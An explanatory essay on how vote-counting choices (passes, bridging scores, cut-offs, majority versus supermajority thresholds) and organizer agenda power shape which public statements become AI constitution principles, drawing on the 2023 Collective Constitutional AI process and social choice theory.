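# How the Choice of Voting and Bridging Rules Decides Which Public Values Become AI Principles

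## How public votes become AI principles

Public input into AI principles is the practice of asking ordinary people to propose and vote on rules for an AI model, then using their votes to write the principles that guide the model's training. Participants mark whether they agree with short sentences such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." Each sentence is called a *statement* during voting. It becomes a *principle* once the *organizer* selects it and rewords it for use in training or instructing a model. The organizer is the body that runs the process and decides how votes count. It may be an AI developer, a research group, or both working together.

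The practice responds to a complaint about who sets the values of widely used chatbots. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that the values language models express tend to reflect a limited slice of society, and they argue that developers should not be the only people deciding how models behave. They also borrow the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that people who disagree about the right principles may still accept a list that came out of a fair procedure. That argument depends heavily on the procedure, including how the votes are counted.

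### Constitutions and Constitutional AI

A constitution, in this field, is the written list of principles that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines it more loosely as a description of the intended values and behavior of an AI system. Carlsmith helped write the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec (short for specification), and Carlsmith thinks the difference in name is unimportant.

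Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, trains a chatbot to follow such a list. It builds on an older technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict which response people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its responses score well with the preference model. In Constitutional AI, a grader model makes many of these comparisons. It receives a prompt, two candidate responses and one principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the response that fits the principle better. Its picks over a large set of prompts train the preference model, which is then used to train the chatbot. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the training data on helpfulness still came from human comparisons.

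The method uses sentences in plain English, so the public could write them, as the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) explained when it announced its work with Anthropic. CIP develops ways for the public to steer AI.

If a value never reaches the list, the grader makes no comparisons based on it. The model still responds when a user raises the subject, but its behavior then follows the *default*, which is whatever its other training and instructions happen to produce. Someone also chose that training and those instructions, or let them arise without a deliberate choice.

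### The steps of a public input process

Anthropic and CIP ran such a process in 2023 and published the judgment calls they made, so it is a good guide to the steps. They used Polis, an open-source platform where participants write statements and vote on one another's. The organizers' staff made the other decisions, sometimes using software for the sorting.

The first step is to recruit participants. Anthropic and CIP considered advertising on social media and starting from affinity groups of people who work in AI, then settled on a representative sample of US adults. A survey company supplied 1,002 people who matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching on race. In pilot runs, unscreened participants had sent in confused or off-topic text, so screening questions removed anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed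 it with friends or family. This gave cleaner data but excluded people who had paid no attention to AI from the vote.

The organizers then wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on and examples to copy. Seven came directly from principles in Anthropic's in-house constitution. The organizers chose the rest to represent a range of views, from prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities to protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful. Huang and colleagues call the choice of seeds inherently subjective but doubt that it changed the outcome much, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. They are probably right about votes, but the seeds may have had more influence on ideas, because those early voters had little else to read before writing their own statements.

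Participants wrote the remaining statements in response to the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding a new one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements.

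After moderation, 275 statements remained. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, states that CIP "unilaterally moderated" the process, using criteria the two organizations had agreed in advance. CIP removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or badly phrased, though it rewrote them instead where it could. Few people would object to most of these removals, but the organizers also excluded statements they judged technically infeasible or aimed at the product rather than its values. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because, they reasoned, the model had no means of reporting anything. Yet that statement also expresses a view about whether an AI owes more to its user or to the law, and participants could vote on that view only if someone else happened to propose it in another form.

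Participants voted while statements were being collected. On Polis a participant can *agree*, *disagree* or *pass*, and a pass means that the person has seen the statement and is neutral or unsure. The treatment of passes can decide whether a statement is accepted. If 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass, approval is 60% when passes count in the total and 75% when they do not. An organizer who requires at least 75% approval would therefore accept the statement only if passes are excluded.

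A pass also differs from a missing vote, and most votes are missing because each person sees only some of the statements, which is called *sparse voting*. Participants in the 2023 process cast 34 votes on average, out of a final pool of 275 statements, and Polis's software chose which statements each of them saw. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement received roughly 120 votes from a sample of a thousand people. Treated as a random draw, 120 votes with 70% approval have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction. In a subgroup with a third of the voters, the margin grows to about 14 points. Two statements that fall on opposite sides of a cutoff may therefore differ only by chance, and any method that scores subgroups separately has fewer votes behind each score than one that pools everybody.

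Next the organizer needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure for turning individual votes into a collective ranking or selection. Three families matter most for AI principles. Majority support selects the statements that more than half of all voters approve. A consensus threshold selects those with overall approval at or above a fixed high share, such as 75%. A bridging rule gives a statement a higher score when people who usually disagree both approve it. Anthropic and CIP chose a bridging rule without input from the participants. They used the score that Polis calls group-aware consensus, which Huang and colleagues describe as some protection against a "tyranny of the majority".

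Once statements are ranked, the organizer must still set a *cut-off*, the score or list length at which to stop accepting them. Here the organizers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written, and went down the public's ranking until they had 95 as well. They did this because training was more likely to work on a list that resembled one that had worked before. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point, and they name alternatives. The organizers could have matched the number of principles instead of ideas, or kept every statement and let its score determine how often it was used in training, which would have removed the need for a cut-off.

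Three people then independently merged statements that made the same point and settled their differences by discussion. For example, three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Without merging, an idea that many people had submitted in slightly different words would have appeared several times on the list and weighed more in training. Arguably this would not have been a distortion, since an idea that many people bother to write down may deserve the extra weight. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it was not sure it had made the right choice.

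The organizers reworded the public's statements as instructions for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible and considered a fixed template quoting each public statement word for word, but rejected it because it departed from the style that had worked in earlier training.

Finally, Anthropic's staff trained a model on the public list, which involved further choices. They used the same prompts as for the in-house constitution. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts, and such principles would barely affect the model. The list also did not rank the principles, so when two conflicted, the trade-off was left to the model.

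### Who writes the principles in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought public input, but neither has put its main document to a vote. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's 2023 list, while its commercial Claude models kept a constitution that employees had curated. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a thousand people in 19 countries ranked sample responses instead of voting on statements, and the company decided internally which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

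Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists several Claude models as authors alongside Anthropic staff, and thanks external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen of these reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. In October, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026) still introduced Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, as the constitution's primary author. Anthropic's description of how it wrote the document mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. The company does ask its users for their views. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey of 81,000 people in 159 countries, but the survey asked what they wanted from AI, not which rules an AI should follow.

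The form of the document has also changed. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, so a winning statement could be added as another item. The new one is a long explanation of values and the reasons behind them, which Claude uses to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. A drafter would now have to work a winning statement into this explanation, and the statement would probably change more in the process than "AI should be respectful" did.

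OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the drafting of the Model Spec as an open internal process. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one input, along with internal testing, safety policy and the needs of new products. The latest revision, announced on October 29, 2026, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them.

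So far, public votes have shaped experiments and some revisions, but staff still write the principles. If developers give votes a larger role, the way votes are counted will need more attention than it usually gets. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, covers scoring and cut-off in the 2023 process with a single phrase, "selecting guidelines based on the votes". The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the same process as "a kind of rule by the majority", although the organizers had picked their score partly to guard against majority rule. The mistake is easy to make because participants do the same thing under either rule, which is to read a statement and agree, disagree or pass.

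Suppose an organizer counts the same votes twice, first by majority support and then by a bridging rule, and gets two different lists of principles. Both rules are defensible, so the organizer's choice between them helps decide how the AI will behave.

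## Agenda power: deciding by choosing the procedure

Political scientists call the organizer's advantage in that example *agenda power*, which is power over an outcome that comes from setting the options or the procedure rather than from voting. Someone with agenda power may decide which options people vote on, in what order they vote, how to count the votes, or what happens if nothing passes. The organizer of a public input process can hold all four of these powers, although the order of the votes matters far less on a platform like Polis than in a legislature.

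### Keeping options off the ballot

In a 1962 essay, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that checking who got their way in a town council's decisions doesn't fully show who runs the town, because it misses every issue that someone kept away from the council. They described keeping issues from being decided as a second face of power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called it "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

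Moderation can work this way in a public input process. The organizers of the 2023 experiment removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as infeasible, so there were no votes on it to count and no aggregation rule could select it.

Bachrach and Baratz defined power more strictly than most people who write about agendas. They held that power exists only when two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of a penalty. An organizer threatens nobody, so by this definition it has no power over participants. Bachrach and Baratz classed manipulation as a kind of force, because the person manipulated never gets to choose whether to comply. An organizer who secretly picked a counting rule to get a particular result would be closer to manipulation. They also measured power by the number of people it affects, which could be very large in this case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points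 out that the winning principles govern the model in all cases, even when the user disagrees with them.

Another political scientist, William Riker, studied how people win by changing what a choice is about, which he called heresthetic. A politician who cannot win on the question at hand may raise a second one that divides the majority. Seed statements could have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues tagged eight of their 21 seeds as potentially controversial, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Nothing suggests that they meant to divide participants, but Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, so a few divisive statements can change the groups and therefore the bridging scores of all the other statements.

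### The order of the votes

Suppose three people must agree on one of three rules for what a chatbot does when a user asks for its view on gun control. Under Balance, the chatbot sets out the main positions and takes no side. Under Opinion, it names the position it finds most convincing. Under Refusal, it declines to discuss the subject.

The three people are a teacher, a journalist and a parent. The teacher wants pupils to get information and therefore ranks Refusal last. The journalist thinks giving both sides equal room misleads readers more than silence does. The parent wants the chatbot to stay out of politics and worries most about its opinions.

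| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Balance | Opinion | Refusal |
| Journalist | Opinion | Refusal | Balance |
| Parent | Refusal | Balance | Opinion |

Each person has a sensible ranking, but the group has none. Balance beats Opinion by two votes to one, Opinion beats Refusal by two to one, and Refusal beats Balance by two to one. This is a *voting cycle*. Suppose a chair runs the decision in two rounds, with two candidates in the first and the winner against the remaining candidate in the second. The chair's choice of order then picks the rule:

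| First round | Winner | Second round | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance against Opinion | Balance | Balance against Refusal | Refusal |
| Opinion against Refusal | Opinion | Opinion against Balance | Balance |
| Refusal against Balance | Refusal | Refusal against Opinion | Opinion |

Whichever candidate the chair holds back until the second round wins, but voters who anticipate this can change the result. If Refusal is held for the second round, the teacher knows that a first-round win for Balance leads to Refusal, the teacher's worst outcome, and so votes for Opinion, which wins and then beats Refusal. A chair who expects strategic voting can still get any of the three results, but needs a different order for each.

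In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this problem extends well beyond small puzzles. He studied majority voting on policies that vary in several ways at once, as AI rules might vary in how cautious and how opinionated they are. Usually, every such policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. Liu explains in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* that when this happens, all possible policies belong to a single cycle. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, so a chair who controls the order of votes could reach nearly any result.

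*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much power a chair can have. The chair makes three proposals in turn, and a majority of the three voters accepts each one. The group ends with a policy that all three voters like less than the one they started with.

McKelvey's result depends on voters who judge each proposal as if it were the last. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that voters who think ahead can limit a chair who must fix the sequence of proposals in advance, and that the limit depends on the policy in force at the start. Ali and colleagues later modeled a chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. She gets her favorite policy even from voters who think ahead, provided that there are enough rounds and that, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and a majority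 both prefer. In the standard model, the second condition almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions and typically fails when they vary along one or two.

Feld, Grofman and Miller reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Limits on Agenda Control*. They found that majority votes move a group toward the center much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle. A chair who wants an extreme result may need a long, odd-looking series of votes that people would notice.

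These are theorems, and real chairs know less about voters than the chairs in the models do. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tested agenda control on real groups, starting with a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to choose the size and makeup of its fleet by majority vote at one meeting. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Because members could not vote on hundreds of fleets at once, the agenda had to break the choice into smaller questions, such as how many aircraft to have, and each answer would remove some of the remaining fleets.

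They used a theory of how members would answer such questions to design the agenda, and the club chose the fleet they wanted. They also ran several series of experiments in which they paid participants according to the option their committee chose, so the researchers knew everyone's preferences in advance. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly why the method worked.

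### Approving statements one at a time

The flying club could have only one fleet, so its members had to choose between options. Participants on Polis judge each statement separately, so each statement gets its own score, such as the share of voters who approve it. Ranking statements by score cannot produce a cycle. If three statements have 80%, 70% and 60% approval, the first is ahead of the other two regardless of the order in which people voted.

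Suppose the teacher, the journalist and the parent also vote this way, each approving their first two choices and disapproving of the last. Every candidate then has two approvals out of three, or 67%. Under majority support, all three become principles, and the chatbot is instructed to balance, give opinions and refuse. Under a 75% consensus threshold, none passes, and the default decides what the chatbot does. The organizer can switch between these results by changing the threshold, without changing the order of the votes.

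Order may still have small effects. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy) reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a series of yes-or-no proposals they knew in advance. Members traded votes in ways that favored the early proposals, even when a chair controlled the sequence. But vote trading requires people to know what is coming and be able to return a favor, which a thousand strangers voting once on a website can hardly do.

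The organizer's power therefore lies mainly in choosing the score, the groups, the cut-off and the default. With a bridging score, the organizer must also decide what counts as a group. In 2023, Polis's standard method placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divided them into two groups. Huang and colleagues chose not to use demographic information in their analysis, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular communities. As a result, a religious or ethnic minority could affect the bridging score as a group only if its members voted alike.

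The cut-off can matter as much as the score. In 2023 the cut-off came to 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median statement scored 0.70. A cut-off at the median would have let in half of the 275 statements. Many statements therefore scored close to the cut-off, and a slightly different choice would probably have changed the list.

The stricter the score and the cut-off, the more the AI's behavior depends on the default and on whoever shaped that default. When the developer is also the organizer, a strict rule leaves it with more of the decisions, even if it chose the rule out of respect for people who disagree.

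### The argument that the rule-chooser holds hidden power

A critic could turn these points into an argument with three premises:

1. Defensible aggregation rules give different lists of principles from the same votes.
2. The organizer picks the rule.
3. Participants neither choose the rule nor see what it changes.

If all three premises are true, the organizer helps decide how the AI behaves in a way that voters cannot observe. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

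Different rules can pick different winners from the same ratings. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated* (Du, 2026) compares two established ways of making one recommendation for two users. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. Suppose the two users rate one restaurant 10 and 3, and another 6 and 6. The first restaurant wins on the total, 13 to 12, and the second wins on the lower rating, 6 to 3. The bridging scores that Polis and Remesh (another platform for large online consultations) use can also rank the same two statements in opposite order.

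But these examples do not show how often the rules disagree in practice. Du selected 600 of the 1,000 sets of ratings in each experiment because the two methods disagreed on them. *Complexities of Majority Voting* treats the size of the difference as a question to ask about a given set of ballots. For AI principles, the best evidence would be a recount of real votes under several rules, counting the statements that change places. The recount should also check whether those changes are larger than chance, since sparse voting leaves wide margins of error. Huang and colleagues left this sensitivity analysis to future work, but they released their data, so others can do it.

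Records of who made the decision can establish the second premise. In the 2023 process, the organizers chose the score, but they adopted one that Polis's designers had already built and used the platform's standard method to form the groups. Some of the power therefore belongs to the people who write the software. An AI model could also end up choosing the method. Du gave three language models the two users' ratings and asked for a joint recommendation without specifying how to combine them. When the two methods disagreed, the models settled on one option between 93% and 98% of the time, although nobody had told them the choice of method was theirs. An organizer who asks a model to summarize what the public wants without naming a rule may unknowingly let the model choose one.

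The third premise is partly a claim about what participants knew. The instructions for the 2023 participants invited them to vote on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and did not mention group scores or a cut-off, though the site's list of frequently asked questions may have. A participant who read only the instructions could reasonably have expected that any rule most people agreed with would be included. Even *Alignment as Jurisprudence* wrongly describes the process as majority rule, so participants may well have made the same mistake. Researchers could find out by asking them, for instance, what they think happens to a statement that 60% of people approve.

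### Influence and control

Even if all three premises are true, the organizer may have influence without control. It has *influence* if its choice of rule changes the list, and *control* if it can also predict the change and choose the rule to get it. McKelvey's chair has control because the chair knows how everyone would vote on every pair of options. An organizer who settles on a score before anyone votes cannot tell which particular statements will gain from a bridging rule, because participants have not yet written most of the statements and the software has not yet formed the groups.

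An organizer that chooses a bridging rule has partial control over which values become principles. It can often tell what kind of statement will gain, because the rule favors agreement between groups whoever the voters are. For example, an organizer that wants its chatbot to avoid political disputes could choose a bridging rule before seeing any votes and expect most contested values to fail.

The organizers of the 2023 process expected this kind of effect, since they chose their score partly to protect small groups that strongly dissent. They also wrote that they wanted design decisions "not likely to bias the process towards or against any particular outputs". These aims are hard to reconcile, because such a score protects dissenting groups by holding some statements back. The organizers may have meant only that they favored no particular opinion, which is a weaker kind of neutrality.

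When the organizer picks the rule matters more than why. An organizer who picks it after the votes are in can work out the list under every rule and keep the one it likes best, which gives it full control over which of the available lists wins. The chair in Ali and colleagues' model similarly gains power by waiting to see each result before making the next move. Evidence that the organizer fixed the rule before the votes came in would rule this out. Huang and colleagues say that they set their moderation criteria ahead of time, but they do not say when they settled on the score. Tying the cut-off to the 95 ideas in the in-house constitution limited their freedom to adjust the list afterward.

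The word "hidden" in the charge can mean two things. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from issues that stay off because of a general bias in how a community works. A counting rule can go unnoticed for either reason. An organizer may know that its rule will exclude certain values and keep quiet about it, or it may adopt the platform's usual score without anyone asking what a different score would have done.

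The 2023 process looks much more like the second case. Huang and colleagues published the formula and the cut-off, listed their subjective decisions, and described the choice of aggregation method as one of several "researcher degrees of freedom". A reader of the paper can find the rule easily, though a participant who saw only the voting page may never have learned of it. The paper does not include the list that a different rule would have produced, so the rule's effect went mostly unexamined. This is a smaller fault than concealing the rule, but the result for the people who voted is much the same.

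### Every vote needs some rule

An organizer could fairly reply that somebody has to choose a voting method and every method favors some results over others, so choosing one is not in itself an abuse. Objecting to any choice of method would mean objecting to voting. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that existing impossibility results rule out a single method with every property people might want, so no organizer could have avoided the problem by finding a perfect one.

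Riker argued that if results depend on procedure as well as preferences, it makes little sense to call them the will of the people, and that the main use of voting is to remove bad officials. Gerry Mackie, another political theorist, replied that the voting paradoxes behind this view matter less than Riker supposed. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, but also that Riker had the implications nearly backward. In Ingham's view, the paradoxes are troubling for theories of democracy that give ordinary citizens a limited role, as Riker's did, and much less so for theories in which citizens determine policy themselves. If Ingham is right, public input into AI may be more exposed to the problem than a direct democracy would be, because participants judge the statements while the organizer decides almost everything else.

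The organizer is right that someone must apply a rule, but it does not follow that the organizer should choose it. Du distinguishes an AI model's ability to carry out a rule from the authority to select one. In the experiments, some users told the models that the choice of method belonged to the users and that the model should consult them if reasonable methods led to different options. Across 3,600 such cases where the two methods disagreed, the models went ahead with a recommendation only once. Almost every time, they explained which option each method would lead to and asked the users how to combine their preferences.

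Two people choosing a film can answer that question in a minute, but a thousand participants would need another rule to combine their answers, which raises the same question of who chose it. An organizer can still show people what each rule would do, and *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) recommends logging the rule and its results so that affected groups can check whether it suppresses disagreement. The organizer therefore still has a duty to give reasons for its choice and to fix the rule before it sees the votes. These duties are heaviest for a developer that runs its own process, because it also shapes the default that applies when a statement fails.

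## Majority support and consensus thresholds

Majority support and consensus thresholds are the simplest rules an organizer can choose because each uses only one number per statement, its *approval share*. This is the number of people who agree with the statement divided by the number of votes the organizer counts. Under majority support, the organizer selects a statement if its approval share is greater than 1/2. Under a consensus threshold, the share must be at least α, a fraction the organizer sets, such as 0.75.

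Whether a threshold means "more than" or "at least" matters only when approval lands exactly on it. If 120 people vote on a statement, majority support requires 61 approvals and "at least 75%" requires 90. Lackner and Maly (2020), in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, define thresholds with "more than", so a 75% threshold would require 91, and they describe the Baseball Hall of Fame's 75% rule both ways. An organizer should state which one it means, since scores can bunch near the cut-off, as they did in 2023.

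### Counting or dropping passes

The choice of which votes to count matters much more. In *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule points out that a rule calling for "a majority" is incomplete until someone specifies a majority of what. Vermeule's example is a body of 100 members in which 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. If 40 participants agree with a statement about AI, 20 disagree and 40 pass, an organizer could treat the passes in at least three ways:

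| How a pass counts | Calculation | Approval share | Result under majority support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a full vote | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% | Not selected |
| As half a vote | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% | Not selected, by one vote |
| Not at all | 40 ÷ 60 | 67% | Selected |

With passes dropped, the statement would even reach a threshold of two-thirds. With passes counted in full, it falls well short of half.

Polis counts each pass as a full vote when calculating approval within a group, according to *Representative Comments* in The Computational Democracy Project's documentation for the software. In a GitHub discussion of the code, a contributor objected that a pass therefore lowers a statement's approval score as much as a disagreement does, and suggested weighting it at perhaps half. Someone replied that the two do differ, but worried that an adjustable setting would leave users unsure which version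 of the score they were seeing.

How to count passes depends on a guess about why people pass. Some are undecided, some do not care, and some do not understand the statement. Counting passes in full keeps out statements on which most people have no view, which seems right if a principle needs positive support. It also rejects technical statements that hardly anyone opposes. Dropping passes avoids this but can let a handful of enthusiasts decide the result, so an organizer who drops them probably also needs to require a minimum number of votes.

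If the 2023 process had counted all 1,002 participants in each statement's total, including those who did not vote on it, a statement with about 120 votes could not have scored above 12%.

### The case for majority support

The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options and proved that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

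- The method gives one definite result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters equally, so it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- It treats both options equally, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too. This condition is called *neutrality*.
- It responds to votes. If there is a tie and one voter moves toward an option, that option wins, and an option that is already ahead stays ahead when it gains a vote.

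Hansen (2009) sets out the short proof in *Kenneth O. May*. Suppose equal numbers favor each option. If everyone switched sides, the counts would stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to switch, so it must be a tie. One extra vote then breaks the tie, and further votes on that side keep it ahead.

For AI principles, the two options are to adopt a statement or to leave the matter to the default. May's version of majority rule compares yes votes with no votes and ignores passes, so an organizer that includes passes in the total cannot rely on May's theorem. With 40 people in favor, 20 against and 40 passing, the statement fails. If everyone switched sides, leaving 20 in favor and 40 against, it would still fail. The default wins both times, which violates neutrality.

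May's theorem also covers only a single choice between two options. Hansen recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that with more options, many other methods meet May's conditions. Voting on statements one at a time keeps each choice between two options, but the winning statements may conflict, as with the chatbot told to be balanced, give opinions and refuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes another argument for majority rule, the Rae-Taylor theorem. If each person is equally likely to favor either option and everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting what they want. Equal stakes are doubtful here, because a statement about how an AI should discuss disability may matter a great deal to disabled people and very little to most other voters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes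 differ, the rule that does the most good overall weights each vote by how much the voter has at stake, but agree, disagree and pass votes do not record stakes.

### The case for a higher threshold

In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered which voting rule a person would want before knowing which side of later votes they would be on. Their argument, available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, gives no special status to a threshold of one half. As the required share of votes rises, the person's expected loss from being outvoted falls, reaching zero when everyone must agree. But reaching a decision also takes more time and effort, which increase steeply near unanimity because each voter can hold out for better terms.

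The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason why that rule should set the threshold at half, and thought 51% hardly better than 49%. For decisions that could seriously harm someone, such as changes to property rights, they expected people to want something close to unanimity.

Participants in a public input process do not bargain with one another, so the drawback of a high threshold is that it leaves more to the chatbot's default behavior. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe a driller who shares an oil pool with other owners and may welcome collective limits on drilling but still vote against the quota the majority sets. Unanimity would protect the driller from that quota, but people who dislike a chatbot's default have to live with it even though nobody voted for it. A high threshold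 therefore protects people only if an unwanted principle usually harms them more than going without a principle they wanted.

The standard objection to high thresholds is that they favor whatever happens when nothing passes. In *Counting the Many*, a history of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg argues that these rules give a veto to powerful minorities as readily as to vulnerable ones, and cites the US Senate filibusters against civil rights laws. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia backed a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. It won majorities in 77 of 79 districts, but the government had required 60% of the province-wide vote, so the old system stayed.

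Schwartzberg also gives an example that seems to favor higher thresholds. In 2008, 52.3% of California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage, which a 60% requirement would have stopped. But Schwartzberg warns minorities against relying on supermajority rules, because a threshold cannot distinguish the groups that need protection from those that do not.

A bias toward one option may be fair when there is a good reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a jury that presumes a defendant innocent. A developer could argue for a similar presumption in favor of safety rules that its experts wrote. A presumption in favor of a default that nobody deliberately chose is harder to defend.

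The political scientist Adam Przeworski notes that supermajority rules have no logical connection to the status quo, even though they protect it in practice. An organizer could choose a fallback other than the status quo, or treat a statement and its opposite as a pair and adopt whichever has more support. Suppose 60% of people want a chatbot to keep its political opinions to itself and 40% want it to share them. At a 75% threshold, both statements fail and the chatbot keeps its current behavior. Under majority support, it would keep its opinions to itself.

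### Judging each statement on its own

A threshold rule judges each statement only by the votes on that statement, however high the threshold is. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) studied rules for deciding which options a society should accept when it may accept any number. They proved that only threshold rules meet four conditions: the rule judges each option independently of the others, ignores who cast which vote, treats two options alike if every voter values them equally, and keeps accepting an option when one more voter comes to approve it.

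The proof starts with votes in which some people approve every option and the rest approve none. The threshold is the smallest number of approvers at which the rule accepts any option. The rule must then accept that option whenever it has at least that many approvals, because the result doesn't depend on who the approvers are or how people voted on other options, and extra approvals cannot cause a rejection. The condition about equally valued options extends the same threshold to every option.

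The result does not determine how high the threshold should be, since this family includes majority support as well as the rules that accept everything or nothing. The model also assumes that every voter judges every option, but voting on Polis is sparse.

Judging each statement independently has a drawback. Dong and colleagues point out that approval scores cannot distinguish scattered dissent from the united objection of one minority. Suppose 70 of 100 people approve "The AI should use humor" and 70 approve "The AI should treat miracles as legends". The 30 who dislike humor mildly prefer a serious tone and agree about little else. The 30 who reject the statement about miracles are all devout, and they like it least of all the statements. Every threshold rule treats the two statements alike because both have 70% approval.

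An organizer could see the difference only by looking at how the same people voted on other statements or how strongly they object, and independence rules out using either. Bridging rules use the votes on other statements to form groups. Dong and colleagues propose veto rules that let a united minority block the options it ranks lowest.

They also measured how often majority support accepts an option that a united minority could have blocked if each group had veto power in proportion to its size. In one dataset, people ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. Majority support accepted at least one such response in 50 of the 319 cases. It also accepted such an option in 37 of 60 cases based on a survey about who should get donated kidneys, but in none of nine political elections. How often this happens seems to depend heavily on the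 subject and on how opinions divide.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed list length

Instead of setting a threshold, an organizer can fix the length of the list, for example by taking the top 50 statements. Lackner and Maly illustrate threshold rules with ten voters and eight options, which receive 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals. A threshold of more than half accepts five options. With the same votes, a fixed list of three would leave out options with 80% and 60% approval. A list of six would include an option that only three of the ten voters approve, and would need a tiebreak to choose which one.

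If the list has a fixed length, whether a statement makes it depends on which other statements are proposed. Suppose the list has room for four statements, and the one in fourth place has eight approvals. If someone proposes a ninth statement and nine voters approve it, the one with eight approvals drops to fifth place and off the list, even though nobody has changed their mind about it. With the threshold, it would stay.

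Fixing the length of the list gives the organizer more agenda power than a threshold does, because removing a popular statement also makes room for another one. Under a threshold, the removal affects only the statement itself. With a fixed length, participants can also crowd out rivals by submitting one idea several times in different words, unless the organizer counts distinct ideas, as Anthropic and CIP did. They set their cut-off score to reach their target length, so a different pool of statements would probably have produced a different cut-off. The advantage of a fixed length is that it guarantees a list of usable size, while a 75% threshold could select three statements or two hundred.

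### What a 30% minority can block and include

Suppose 100 people vote on every statement, nobody passes, and 30 of them always vote together. The table shows how many of the other 70 must agree for a statement to be included.

| | Majority support | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the 30 oppose | 51 | 75, which is impossible |
| Statement that the 30 favor | 21 | 45 |

Under majority support, a minority of 30 in a group of 100 cannot block a statement that everyone else wants, but it needs only 21 allies to include one of its own. At a 75% threshold, it can block any statement, but it needs 45 allies to include one. The higher threshold also makes it easier for others to block the minority's statements, since 26 opponents are enough, whatever their reasons, instead of 50.

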